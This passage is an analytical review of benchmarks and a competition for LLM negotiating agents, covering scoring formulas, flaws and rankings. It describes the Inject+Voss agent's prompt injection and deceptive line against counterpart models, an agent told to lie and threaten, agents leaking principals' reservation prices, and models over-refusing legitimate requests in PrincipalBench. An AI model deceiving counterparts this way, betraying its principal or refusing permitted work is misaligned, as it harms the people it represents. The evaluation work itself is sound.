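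This does not settle whether the models treat every party acceptably, because all three measures can rise while one party stays below its minimum. Pollo and colleagues did not publish final values for all 14 models, so we cannot tell whether the sum, minimum and product would rank them differently. The unanimity rates are the closest available substitute, and ranking the models by them does change the order.

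### Doubts about comparing models

García and colleagues tested whether Eventix needed the other agents. They gave one agent the public description of the game and Eventix's own points, and had it propose a final deal without discussion. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 90% of these trials, compared with 80% when six agents talked. The description makes many preferences easy to guess, such as the environmental group's wish for strong protection. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 could identify 61% of the parties' preferred options before talks began.

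García and colleagues therefore think the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can infer a compromise from the instructions and format its answers correctly, and they reject the claim that it measures communication and negotiation. Their evidence is strongest for the five-party criterion. Working alone, Qwen2.5 32B produced the same deal every time, and that deal satisfied five of the six parties. When six agents running the same model negotiated, they satisfied all six parties in three of ten games, so discussion may help to reach unanimity.

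A simple program is also hard to beat. In Pollo and colleagues' version, each party in turn changes the latest proposal, one issue at a time in random order, until it meets that party's minimum score. The program satisfied at least five parties in 63% of base games and all six in 47%. Only the two larger DeepSeek models satisfied all six more often, and GPT-4 did so in 33% of games. The program calculates every party's score correctly, which the weaker language models often fail to do.

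The ranking also depends on the game. Mistral Small beat Qwen2.5 72B 40% to 30% in one game and lost 0% to 80% in another. The prompt affects scores as well. When Pollo and colleagues varied the reasoning steps the agents had to follow, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5 72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose the prompt that worked best for GPT-4 and used it for the other models, which may have favoured GPT-4.

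Pollo and colleagues also found two errors in the original scoring code, both of which can raise success rates. The code lowered Eventix's minimum by 10 points in every game, which increases the number of successful deals from 55 to 108 (calculated). If Eventix's final proposal was unreadable, the code used its last readable one instead. Pollo and colleagues corrected both errors in their own tests, so their results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

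Another fault affected smaller models. When an agent left out the markers that separate its public message from its private notes, the program sent everything to the other parties, including secret scores. After Pollo and colleagues fixed this, Qwen2.5 7B's success rate fell from 65% to 44%, while Phi-3.5 mini's rose from 10% to 35%.

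## The MIT negotiation competition: value claimed, value created and the counterpart's satisfaction

In LLM-Deliberation, the prompt strongly affected how often GPT-4o mini succeeded. In the MIT negotiation competition, held in February 2025, people around the world competed by writing prompts for negotiating agents. The organisers ran every agent on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so only the prompts differed. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) scored the agents on what they gained, what the two sides gained together and how satisfied the counterpart was.

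### Entrants and scenarios

The competition drew 278 entrants from more than 40 countries, and about 31% of them reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience. Entrants' prompts had to work in any role. The organisers added a line before each prompt telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice. They also set the model to give less random replies, so that differences in results would come mainly from the prompts.

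In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. Entrants then saw their results and could revise their prompts. The final round had 197 agents. In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role.

| Scenario | Issues | Negotiations | Average agreement rate | Lowest and highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table (preliminary) | Price only | 64,262 | 75% | 9%, 96% |
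| Used chair | Price only | 38,612 | 68% | 40%, 86% |
| Employment contract | Several | 38,612 | 69% | 44%, 84% |
| Rental contract | Several | 38,612 | 63% | 39%, 87% |

In the chair scenario, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell the chair back to the shop for $40. A deal therefore had a joint surplus of $80. In the two contracts, the negotiators could also create value.

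### The outcomes and their formulas

Vaccaro and colleagues recorded six outcomes:

- **Agreement** is whether the two sides reached a deal.
- **Value claimed** is the agent's surplus in a price-only scenario. No deal scores 0.
- **Points earned** is the agent's deal value in a contract, up to 3,500. No deal scores 500.
- **Value created** is the two sides' points added together, so no deal scores 1,000.
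- **Counterpart subjective value** is the counterpart's rating of the outcome, the fairness, the process and the relationship. It comes from the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire for human negotiators.
- **Efficiency** is the number of messages, with fewer being better.

Vaccaro and colleagues' figures suggest that nearly all of the wide spread between agents in value created comes from failed talks, although they read it as a difference in skill at finding good trades. An agreed employment contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, with a standard deviation of only 87. An agent that closed 44% of its talks on typical terms would average about 2,450 points, and the lowest average of any agent was 2,457. At 84% agreement, the same calculation gives about 3,760, and the highest average was 3,772. The results for the rental contract fit this pattern nearly as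 well.

Pactum's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, one entrant's account, reports that many talks broke down because the agents had not explored all the terms. The account is not disinterested, because Pactum sells negotiation software and the entrant recommends combining language models with conventional algorithms.

### How far to trust a model's satisfaction

Language models, rather than people, filled in the questionnaire from the counterpart's side. To check such ratings, Vaccaro and colleagues took transcripts from an earlier study in which people negotiated with other people or with AI and then answered the same questionnaire. They asked a model to read each transcript, take the person's role and answer the questionnaire. Across 228 cases, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with the people's, so they account for about a third of the variation in the people's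 ratings.

That is a reasonable result for a rough measure, but part of the correlation could come from people and models both disliking failed talks. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report the correlation for agreed deals alone. It would be useful because the competition's own ratings varied little among agreed deals and were much lower after failed talks. After an agreement, the average rating was between 5.6 and 5.7 in all four scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.26. After a failure, it was somewhere between 2.2 and 3.4 (calculated from the overall averages).

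The rating therefore mostly reflects whether the two sides reached a deal. Chair prices varied widely, with a standard deviation of $29 in each side's surplus, yet raters were almost equally satisfied at any price. Such a measure can penalise an agent for driving counterparts away, but it can hardly detect when an agent takes nearly all the surplus in a deal.

### Warmth and dominance

The main finding concerns the prompts' style, which GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, scored from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). A prompt can score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

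Vaccaro and colleagues then fitted a regression for each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

A second version adds the counterpart's warmth and dominance. Since the data include both sides' results, this version also shows how an agent's style relates to what the other side gets. The table multiplies its coefficients by 50 to compare a prompt scoring 75 with one scoring 25. Contracts are in points, and bold marks differences significant at the 5% level.

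| 50 points more of the trait | Warmth: own result | Warmth: counterpart's result | Dominance: own result | Dominance: counterpart's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, all talks | **+$6.00** | **+$13.50** | −$1.00 | −$2.00 |
| Chair, all talks | **+$3.00** | **+$4.50** | **+$3.00** | **−$2.50** |
| Employment, all talks | **+112** | **+149** | +26 | −22 |
| Rental, all talks | **+228** | **+325** | −17 | −51 |
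| Table, agreed deals | **−$6.00** | **+$6.00** | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Chair, agreed deals | −$1.00 | **+$1.50** | **+$4.00** | **−$4.00** |
| Employment, agreed deals | **−33** | **+41** | **+28** | **−35** |
| Rental, agreed deals | **−88** | **+84** | +10 | **−23** |

Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, warmer agents gained more value for themselves, and their counterparts benefited even more. When the two sides reached a deal, warm agents claimed less value, and their counterparts gained roughly what they lost. The advantage of warmth therefore comes from deals that would otherwise have failed. The joint gains in the table correspond to a rise in the agreement rate of about 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the scenario (calculated). Warm agents also asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, both of which were associated with reaching deals.

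Vaccaro and colleagues report that warmth was associated with better results on every key measure. These results are close to a single finding, because value created and subjective value both largely duplicate the agreement rate.

When talks ended in a deal, dominance shifted value from the counterpart to the agent, most clearly in the negotiations over the chair and the employment contract. Across all talks, including those that ended without a deal, dominance significantly improved an agent's own result only for the chair. It did not increase the value created in either contract negotiation.

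The paper also describes dominant agents as prone to impasse, but its main regressions show no significant link between an agent's dominance and its agreement rate in any scenario. The support is mostly indirect. Fifty more points of dominance went with about two more messages per negotiation, and longer negotiations failed more often. In the second version of the regression for the table, one party's dominance did lower agreement.

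These effects are small in any single negotiation. Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% of the variation in points across individual rental negotiations. But luck averages out over hundreds of negotiations, and the agents' average scores in the rental scenario had a standard deviation of only 208 points, so a difference of 228 points could move an agent far up the ranking.

### Different winners on different measures

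The organisers told entrants that the judging criteria would be value claimed, value created, subjective value and efficiency. Vaccaro and colleagues say the overall ranking balanced value claimed against the counterpart's subjective value, but they don't publish the weights, so nobody can recompute the ranking with different weights.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the press release for the paper's publication in *PNAS*, names the agent NegoMate as the overall winner. NegoMate came first on points earned, second on subjective value and third on value created. Allison Brown, a law student, wrote the prompt that came first on value created, according to the University of Georgia School of Law. The agent Inject+Voss came second on value claimed but was in the lowest 12% on subjective value.

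NegoMate used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its prompt required the agent to write a long analysis before bargaining. The agent had to rank its objectives, weigh each item, set a price range and a walk-away point, and guess the counterpart's priorities. It then wrote down an opening stance, a plan for concessions and a bottom line. The prompt also had safeguards to keep these notes from the counterpart.

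Inject+Voss relied on deception. It asked the counterpart to list two offers and then its best and final one, adding, "These will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible." The agent could see all three offers, and it accepted the last. This is a prompt injection, text that gets a model to follow an outsider's instructions. If the trick failed, the agent answered each offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation writer Chris Voss, and accepted only an offer that the counterpart had made five times in a row.

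Five published transcripts have these agents and three others selling the chair. The surpluses are calculated.

| Seller | Warmth, dominance | Price | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95, 20 | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| NegoMate | not published | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| Inject+Voss | not published | $120 | $80 | $0 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95, 85 | $126, with a cushion | $86 | −$6 |
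| The Art of the Deal | 0, 100 | no deal | $0 | $0 |

The Art of the Deal was an agent with instructions to lie, threaten and win at all costs. Its buyer offered $120, which would have given the agent the entire surplus, but it held out for $140 and the buyer left for the shop. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled even to claim value.

Therapist 2.0 did better from an extreme position. Its buyer called $126 "a great compromise" even after mentioning the shop's price of $120. Deals that left one side worse off than walking away also occurred in the table round. The standard deviation of each side's surplus there was $63, but with a joint surplus of about $100, it could not have exceeded $50 if every price had been within the zone of possible agreement.

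Agents in this competition could be warm in manner without being honest or generous. Therapist 2.0 was instructed to build rapport and then exploit any BATNA that the counterpart revealed. Mr. Nice Guy was instructed to "sincerely act as though you're not thinking of your own gain", and its prompt suggested offering a seller $0 in return for finding other customers. Vaccaro and colleagues did not score deception, so their results cannot show whether honest agents did better than dishonest ones.

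They take Inject+Voss's poor subjective value as a sign that exploitation damages the relationship. But the ratings mostly track whether a deal was reached, and an agent that waits for five identical offers will lose many deals, so its low rating may reflect failed talks more than resentment of the trick. The trick was close to a winning strategy on value claimed alone.

### One base model and one pool of entrants

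The round-robin meant that no agent could do well just by drawing weak opponents, but it does not show that warmth caused the better results. Entrants chose their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. The regressions do not control for the entrant's experience or the prompt's length. One prompt, named Loser, consisted of the words "Be the worst negotiator possible" and scored 0 on both traits. Entries like that make cold prompts look worse for reasons unrelated to coldness. A cleaner test would randomly assign prompts that differ only in warmth.

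Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so the benefit of friendly language may partly reflect how that model responds to thanks and questions. A model that better resists prompt injection would take away Inject+Voss's main advantage. The competition included no human counterparts.

An agent's results depended more on its counterpart's warmth than on its own, so a colder pool of entrants would have lowered everyone's scores. Among the 157 entrants whose prompts could be compared across the two rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant on average after the feedback, although warmth had been associated with better results in the first round too. The scenarios also gave both sides reasonable alternatives to a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and keeps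 negotiating however badly the other behaves.

### Lost deals and missing memories

An agent's average score across a tournament reflects how often it fails to reach a deal, which a single match can hide. Finalists each negotiated over the chair 392 times and failed to agree about 124 times on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found that rankings became stable after about 200 negotiations per agent.

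Hard bargaining could still score well under this system. The agent that claimed the most value for the chair averaged $49.13 over all its talks. No agent reached a deal in more than 86% of its talks, so this one must have taken an average of at least $57 of the $80 when it did reach a deal.

The average leaves out anything that happens after a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues modelled their competition on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and "nice" strategies did best. Axelrod's programs met the same opponent many times in a row and could retaliate on the next move after a betrayal. The MIT agents negotiated each deal as strangers, so warmth had to help within a single conversation and deceit had no later consequences. A buyer that had revealed its best offer to Inject+Voss would meet it again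 with the roles reversed and could be tricked by the same message again.

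## AgenticPay: a score for the pair and a score for each side

Liu, Gu and Song (2026) designed *AgenticPay* to test how well language models trade on behalf of users. A model bargains with a copy of itself, whereas each finalist in the MIT competition met nearly 200 other agents. The benchmark scores every deal for the pair, for the buyer and for the seller. The pair's score can rise when an agent gives away money that belongs to its principal, the person or firm it represents.

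### How terms create surplus and price divides it

AgenticPay has 160 tasks across four business scenarios and eight market structures, which range from one buyer and one seller to many of each. The two sides see a product in pictures and text and bargain over a contract with a price and other terms. AgenticPay randomly assigns the weights each side puts on those terms, and neither side sees the other's weights.

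Suppose a factory is buying raw materials. On standard terms it would pay up to $4,000, and the supplier would accept $3,400. Fast delivery is worth another $700 to the factory and costs the supplier $300. A warranty is worth $100 to the factory and costs the supplier $250. Let B be what a set of terms is worth to the buyer, C what it costs the seller, and p the price:

buyer's surplus = B − p, and seller's surplus = p − C

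joint surplus = (B − p) + (p − C) = B − C

The price cancels out, so it only moves surplus from one side to the other. The other terms determine how much there is to divide:

| Terms | Buyer's limit (B) | Seller's limit (C) | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delivery, no warranty | $4,000 | $3,400 | $600 |
| Fast delivery, no warranty | $4,700 | $3,700 | $1,000 |
| Standard delivery, warranty | $4,100 | $3,650 | $450 |
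| Fast delivery, warranty | $4,800 | $3,950 | $850 |

The maximum joint surplus, M, is the largest value of B − C over all possible sets of terms. In this example, M is $1,000. When the terms don't affect each other's value, one can find M term by term, including each extra only if it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

A flexible price also makes Pareto optimality a much stricter test than it was in LLM-Deliberation, where 705 of 720 deals passed. Suppose the factory and the supplier have agreed on standard delivery at $3,700. If they switch to fast delivery and add $500 to the price, each side gains $200. A similar change can improve any deal whose joint surplus is below M, so only deals with fast delivery and no warranty are on the frontier. A deal's joint surplus as a fraction of M therefore measures how close it is to the frontier.

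### Three scores for one contract

Let r_b be the buyer's surplus divided by M and r_s the seller's surplus divided by M. The two fractions add up to 1 on the frontier and to less elsewhere. If the sides agree in round t, the scores are:

GlobalScore = 0.99^(t − 1) × (10 + 80 × 4 × r_b × r_s + 10)

BuyerScore = 0.99^(t − 1) × (10 + 80 × r_b + 10)

SellerScore = 0.99^(t − 1) × (10 + 80 × r_s + 10)

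Liu and colleagues describe one of the 10s as a reward for closing a deal and the other as a reward for efficiency. Both enter the formulas in the same way, so any valid deal earns a 20-point bonus. The other 80 points depend on the deal's quality. In GlobalScore, quality is the Nash product of the two fractions, multiplied by four so that it reaches 1 when the sides split all of M evenly.

A failed negotiation scores −15 × (1 − 0.99^19), or about −2.6, on all three scales. The exponent comes from the 20-round limit and is the same no matter when the talks fail, so walking away early receives the same score as running out of time.

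Here are three contracts that the factory and supplier could sign in the first round, with no deal for comparison:

| Contract | r_b, r_s | Joint surplus | GlobalScore | BuyerScore | SellerScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery at $4,200 | 0.5, 0.5 | $1,000 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast delivery at $3,800 | 0.9, 0.1 | $1,000 | 48.8 | 92 | 28 |
| Standard delivery at $3,700 | 0.3, 0.3 | $600 | 48.8 | 44 | 44 |
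| No deal | 0, 0 | $0 | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

The efficient, lopsided contract and the even, wasteful one both have a GlobalScore of 48.8, but the factory gains $900 from one and $300 from the other. A developer looking only at GlobalScore could not tell whether a model needs to find better terms or divide the gains more evenly.

Wasted surplus also lowers the quality term more than proportionally. When the two sides evenly split a fraction J of the maximum surplus, the quality term is J², so an even deal worth half the maximum gets a quarter of the quality points and scores 40.

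### The bonus for closing

A buyer that pays its full limit gains nothing, yet scores 20 if it agrees in the first round and 16.5 in the last. If it walked away, it would be equally well off but score −2.6. This makes an agent that maximises its score more cautious than one that maximises its principal's surplus. Suppose a buyer has an offer worth 30% of M and could hold out for 50% at the risk of losing the deal. If only surplus matters, it should hold out when it thinks success is more than 60% likely. To maximise BuyerScore, it should hold out only when it thinks success is more than 74% likely, even before counting the points lost to delay.

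That penalty for delay is small. An even, efficient deal still scores 82.6 in round 20, so a pair does better by using every round to discover the value of fast delivery than by settling immediately on standard terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) penalizes delay far more heavily. Its supply-contract negotiations lasted 2.98 rounds on average, and the delay erased 21–34% of the maximum surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. Under AgenticPay's formula, negotiations of that length would lose about 2%.

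An earlier version of AgenticPay had 111 tasks in which the sides bargained over price alone. It weighted closing at 30, quality at 55 and efficiency at 15, so any valid first-round deal earned at least 45 points. The current weights lower that minimum to 20, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose pair A always closes in the first round, and each side gets a quarter of the maximum joint surplus. Pair B closes half its talks in the first round, splitting the whole maximum evenly, and fails in the rest. Both pairs average half the maximum joint surplus. A scores 58.8 with the old weights and 40 with the current ones, while B scores 48.7 with both.

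Liu and colleagues say that they deliberately gave quality more weight than agreement and kept the failure penalty moderate so that agents wouldn't become too risk-averse. These aims are reasonable, but many different weights would meet them, and the choice among those weights would change which pair ranks first.

### How the models rank

Liu and colleagues tested five models that can read images. Three were proprietary, and all have since been superseded: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two, InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, have openly published weights. Gemini led on GlobalScore, BuyerScore and SellerScore. GPT-5.4 and Claude ranked in one order on BuyerScore and the reverse on SellerScore.

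Claude reached the frontier more often than any other model, in 21.2% of cases, but the split was often uneven. GlobalScore penalises uneven splits heavily, which helps explain why Claude did not have the highest GlobalScore.

Few talks ran out of time, but the average agreed contract captured only 57–67% of the maximum joint surplus, depending on the model. The models therefore struggled mostly to find the right non-price terms, since the price two sides agree on doesn't change their joint surplus. An even split at those levels would score between 46 and 56 in the first round.

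An appendix reports standard welfare measures for the same negotiations, counting failures as zero. On this basis, the models averaged 29–54% of the maximum. If the two ranges cover the same negotiations, the lowest-scoring model reached a valid contract in at most about half of them. Some of its failures were probably contracts that left one side worse off than no deal, which the scoring rule also counts as failures.

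Liu and colleagues also ran all 160 tasks with three random seeds, the starting numbers that control chance variation between runs. The main results come from one of these seeds and fall within one standard deviation of the averages. This suggests the scores are repeatable on these tasks, but three runs on the same tasks are not evidence of how the ranking would change with different ones.

The paper also uses the letter Q for two different quantities. In the scoring rule, Q is 4 × r_b × r_s, which runs from 0 to 1, but in a chart of agreed contracts it is r_b × r_s, which cannot exceed 0.25. The contract with two shares of 0.3 has a Q of 0.36 under the first definition and 0.09 under the second. Putting 0.09 into the scoring rule would give 27.2 points instead of the correct 48.8.

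### One model on both sides

The main objection to AgenticPay's scores is that they measure a pair of agents, while a user employs only one. Suppose the supplier's agent is about to sign a fast-delivery contract that gives its principal $800 of the $1,000, then drops the price by $300 for no reason. GlobalScore rises from 71.2 to 100, although the agent has given away $300 of its principal's money. The score falls only if the agent concedes past the midpoint.

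In this example, SellerScore would fall from 84 to 60 and BuyerScore would rise by the same 24 points. For first-round deals on the frontier, the two scores always add up to 120, whatever the price. Because the same model earns both scores, one that concedes too much as a seller looks like a good buyer.

In the price-only version, GPT-5.2 averaged 81.1 as a seller and 58.5 as a buyer over 111 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 76.1 and 63.5. Each pair adds up to 139.6. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude as a seller because its copies conceded more as buyers. Both models closed every deal in about the same number of rounds, so Claude's lead on GlobalScore, 86.9 to 81.7, came almost entirely from more even prices.

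Liu and colleagues also had different models negotiate with each other in that version, with one buyer, one seller and one product:

| Model | SellerScore, self-play | SellerScore, cross-play | BuyerScore, self-play | BuyerScore, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 59.4 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.2 | 83.6 | 62.5 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.4 | 84.5 | 61.3 | 56.4 |
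| Qwen3-14B | 47.5 | 82.4 | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 59.2 | 20.2 | 52.7 |

GPT-5.2 fell from first as a seller in self-play to fourth in cross-play, and Gemini rose from third to first. The top four cross-play SellerScores are within three points, so their order may be due to chance, but Gemini's score rose by 18 points and Qwen's by 35. Qwen had timed out in 31% of its self-play talks, so some of its gain probably came from negotiating with models that could close a deal. Its self-play scores were low in both roles, but against other models it was a strong seller and the weakest buyer of the five.

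Every model scored higher as a seller than as a buyer in cross-play. Liu and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more sales persuasion than buying advice. The prompts may also have contributed to the gap, because they gave the seller an opening price and the buyer only a limit.

The prompts told the buyer to get the best price it could and the seller to maximise profit while being reasonable. They also told both sides to close only when the price seemed "reasonably balanced". An agent that stopped bargaining at a fair-looking price was following part of its instructions, even if it could have got a better deal for the side it represented. The scores cannot distinguish following that instruction from bargaining poorly.

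In the price-only version, all five models had a lower average BuyerScore when one buyer faced several sellers than when it faced one, even though competition between sellers should help a buyer. For the three proprietary models, which always reached a deal, the average fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Their buyers apparently made little use of the rival offers.

### Duty to the principal

Agents sometimes give away their principals' advantages. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that a reply can be honest and useful to the counterpart and still cost the principal money. In one of its tests, GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental for them.

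*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a benchmark for such failures. In one example, a car's owner asks for $15,000, will accept $12,000 and tells the agent to keep that minimum secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent agrees, adding that the owner seems "pretty motivated". Li and Shi count the disclosure as a leak and the concession as capitulation. The benchmark also penalises over-refusal, in which an agent turns down legitimate requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

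Of the 13 models tested, nine did something harmful by the benchmark's definition in fewer than 20% of trials, while three did so in more than half, mostly by over-refusing. On new scenarios, the nine better models leaked information in 18% of trials and over-refused in 9%, while the three over-refusing models leaked in 1% and refused in 82%. Prompting and training could reduce one kind of failure only by increasing the other. The language models used as judges agreed perfectly on a sample of 60 transcripts, but the researchers had chosen clear-cut cases for that check.

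The trade-off matters for contracts with several terms because the two sides must share some information to find a good one. In the raw-materials example, they can only discover the $400 gain from fast delivery if the factory reveals how much it wants speed or the supplier reveals how little speed costs. But an agent that reveals its price limit weakens its own bargaining position and adds nothing to the joint surplus. A joint score rewards the useful disclosure but may not penalise the harmful one.

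Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba over the quantity and total price of a supply contract. More capable models created more surplus. Each provider's most capable models achieved 98.9% of the maximum surplus on average, before any cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier. A model's developer predicted its share of the surplus better than its capability did. As a seller facing other developers' models, Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus. A firm that chose a sales agent by joint surplus could therefore pick Qwen and give nearly three-quarters of the gains to its customers.

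The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of talks, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. AgenticPay scores any contract outside either side's limits as a failure, so it handles this problem better than a plain sum of surpluses would.

People may not notice when their agent bargains badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who swapped the real goods afterwards. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On average, for the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12.

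Opus sellers averaged $24.18 per sale to Haiku buyers and $18.63 to Opus buyers, although these averages cover different mixes of goods. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A market in which every agent runs on the same model cannot show this kind of loss, because no one has a weaker agent.

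### The case for a joint measure

Liu and colleagues defend joint welfare as a goal for systems of agents. The argument is strongest for a company whose model represents people on both sides of many deals. If the model gets better at negotiating lower prices for buyers, the users who are selling lose as much as the buyers gain. Users as a group gain only when agents find better terms or close worthwhile deals that would otherwise have failed. A marketplace that earns a fee on each trade has a similar interest.

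A joint measure can also show when agents have failed both principals. In the raw-materials example, moving from standard terms at $3,700 to fast delivery at $4,200 gives each side another $200. Agents that miss this trade have served neither side well, even if each argued loyally over the price. The average agreed contract in AgenticPay left a third or more of the possible surplus unclaimed, so in most of these talks both principals could have done better.

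It also removes much of the reward for exploiting the counterpart. A buyer whose lies increase its share of the surplus from 50% to 90% raises BuyerScore from 60 to 92 but lowers GlobalScore from 100 to 48.8. However, a lie that moves a lopsided price closer to the middle would raise GlobalScore.

These arguments support counting joint surplus, but they don't establish that an even split deserves as much weight as GlobalScore gives it. The efficient but lopsided contract scores 1.0 on r_b + r_s alone, and the even but wasteful one scores 0.6. GlobalScore ranks them equally because its reward for equal shares offsets the $400 loss in total value. Some buyers and sellers might choose that trade-off, but a principal who has hired an agent to represent one side has not necessarily agreed to it.

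A user choosing an agent needs to know how it performs against other people's agents, and Zhu and colleagues use cross-play to test this. If each agent meets the same range of counterparts in both roles, an evaluator can also use cross-play to measure how much the agent changes the joint surplus, as well as how much its own side gets. A generous seller would raise its counterparts' results at its own principal's expense, while a seller that finds better terms could raise both sides' results.

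## TERMS-Bench: surplus won from a simulated counterpart

In AgenticPay, Qwen3-14B's seller score rose by 35 points when it negotiated with other models instead of copies of itself. The score doesn't separate Qwen's own skill from the effect of its opponents. Cross-play rankings, such as PieArena's, average over many opponents but still depend on which models are in the pool. TERMS-Bench, released in May 2026, replaces the opposing model with a program whose rules the evaluators know completely. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) used it to test 13 language models on price negotiations.

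### A counterpart with known rules

The agent buys or sells one item over at most ten rounds. Before each negotiation, the simulator draws the counterpart's hidden type, which consists of its reservation value, its urgency from 0 to 1, and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent sees only prices and messages.

After each offer, the program accepts, walks away or makes a counter-offer. It is more likely to accept a better offer, to accept when its urgency is high, and to accept as the deadline approaches. It never agrees to a price beyond its own reservation value. It can walk away only from the fifth round on, and only when the agent's offer is worse for it than that value. Its counter-offers follow a formula:

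new price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation value) + random noise

Here λ is the fraction of the counterpart's remaining room that it gives up. To calculate λ, the program starts with 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency, then adds 0.10 for a conciliatory stance or subtracts 0.10 for an aggressive one. It then subtracts an amount that grows with the agent's recent concessions and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

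Suppose a neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 has a reservation value of $80 and last asked for $140. If the agent has not changed its offer recently, λ is 0.26 and the seller's next price is about $124. If the seller is instead aggressive, belongs to the harshest family in the table below, and faces an agent that has been raising its offers by a tenth of the permitted price range each round, λ falls to zero and the price stays near $140, so conceding quickly can stop the seller from conceding at all.

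The simulator has six families of counterpart, and the agent does not know which one it faces:

| Family | What drives its prices | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mainly its own type | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Mainly its own type | Nothing |
| Expressive | More strongly, the agent's recent offers | Its stance |
| Strategic | More strongly, the agent's recent offers | Nothing |
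| Stochastic | A moderate reaction to the agent, with very noisy prices | Its stance, unreliably |
| Adversarial | A harsh reaction to the agent; 80% are aggressive | Always tense and pressing |

GPT-5.2 writes the counterpart's messages, but only after the program has fixed the move and the price.

Zhang and colleagues use three kinds of case in equal numbers. In the ordinary cases, there is a zone of possible agreement (ZOPA), meaning that some price benefits both sides. The urgent cases are the same except that the counterpart tends to be in more of a hurry, which tests whether an agent takes advantage of time pressure. The no-deal cases have no ZOPA. Every agent plays the same 1,800 negotiations, 1,200 with a ZOPA and 600 without.

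### Surplus efficiency and correct refusals

The main score, surplus efficiency, covers only the 1,200 cases where a beneficial deal exists. For each one, the evaluators divide the agent's surplus by the width of the zone, which is the maximum joint surplus. A failed negotiation counts as zero. They then average the results. As in the item game, scoring failures as zero makes this average a product of two factors:

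surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average share per agreed deal

Take ten negotiations in which the buyer's limit is $120 and the seller's is $80, so the zone is $40 wide. Two buyers approach them differently:

| Buyer | Deals | Price | Agreement rate | Share per deal | Surplus efficiency | Seller's total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 8 of 10 | $90 | 80% | 75% | 0.60 | $80 |
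| Mild | 10 of 10 | $98 | 100% | 55% | 0.55 | $180 |

The firm buyer scores higher, although its two failed deals reduce the joint surplus from $400 to $320 and the seller gets less than half as much. When a deal fails, surplus efficiency counts only the agent's own loss.

In a no-deal case, any agreement is a mistake by at least one side. If the buyer's limit is $80 and the seller's is $100, their surpluses at price p are 80 − p and p − 100, which add up to −20 at every price. At $90 each side loses $10, while at $75 the buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $25. A perfect agent would therefore agree in only 1,200 of the 1,800 negotiations, or 67%. Zhang and colleagues report agreement separately for feasible and no-deal cases.

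The simulated counterpart never crosses its own limit, so a deal in a no-deal case means the agent has crossed the agent's limit. Of the 13 models, only Qwen3.6-Plus did this, and only once. The test is too easy to rank the models, at least against a counterpart that doesn't make mistakes.

### The reference policy and the sources of the shortfall

Knowing the program's rules also lets Zhang and colleagues calculate how well an ideal player would do. Their reference policy knows the formulas and the probability of each type, but not the type it is facing. It works backwards from the last round, after which failure is worth zero. At every earlier point it compares accepting the current price, leaving, and making each possible offer. The value of an offer is:

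chance of acceptance × surplus at that price + chance of a counter-offer × expected value of continuing

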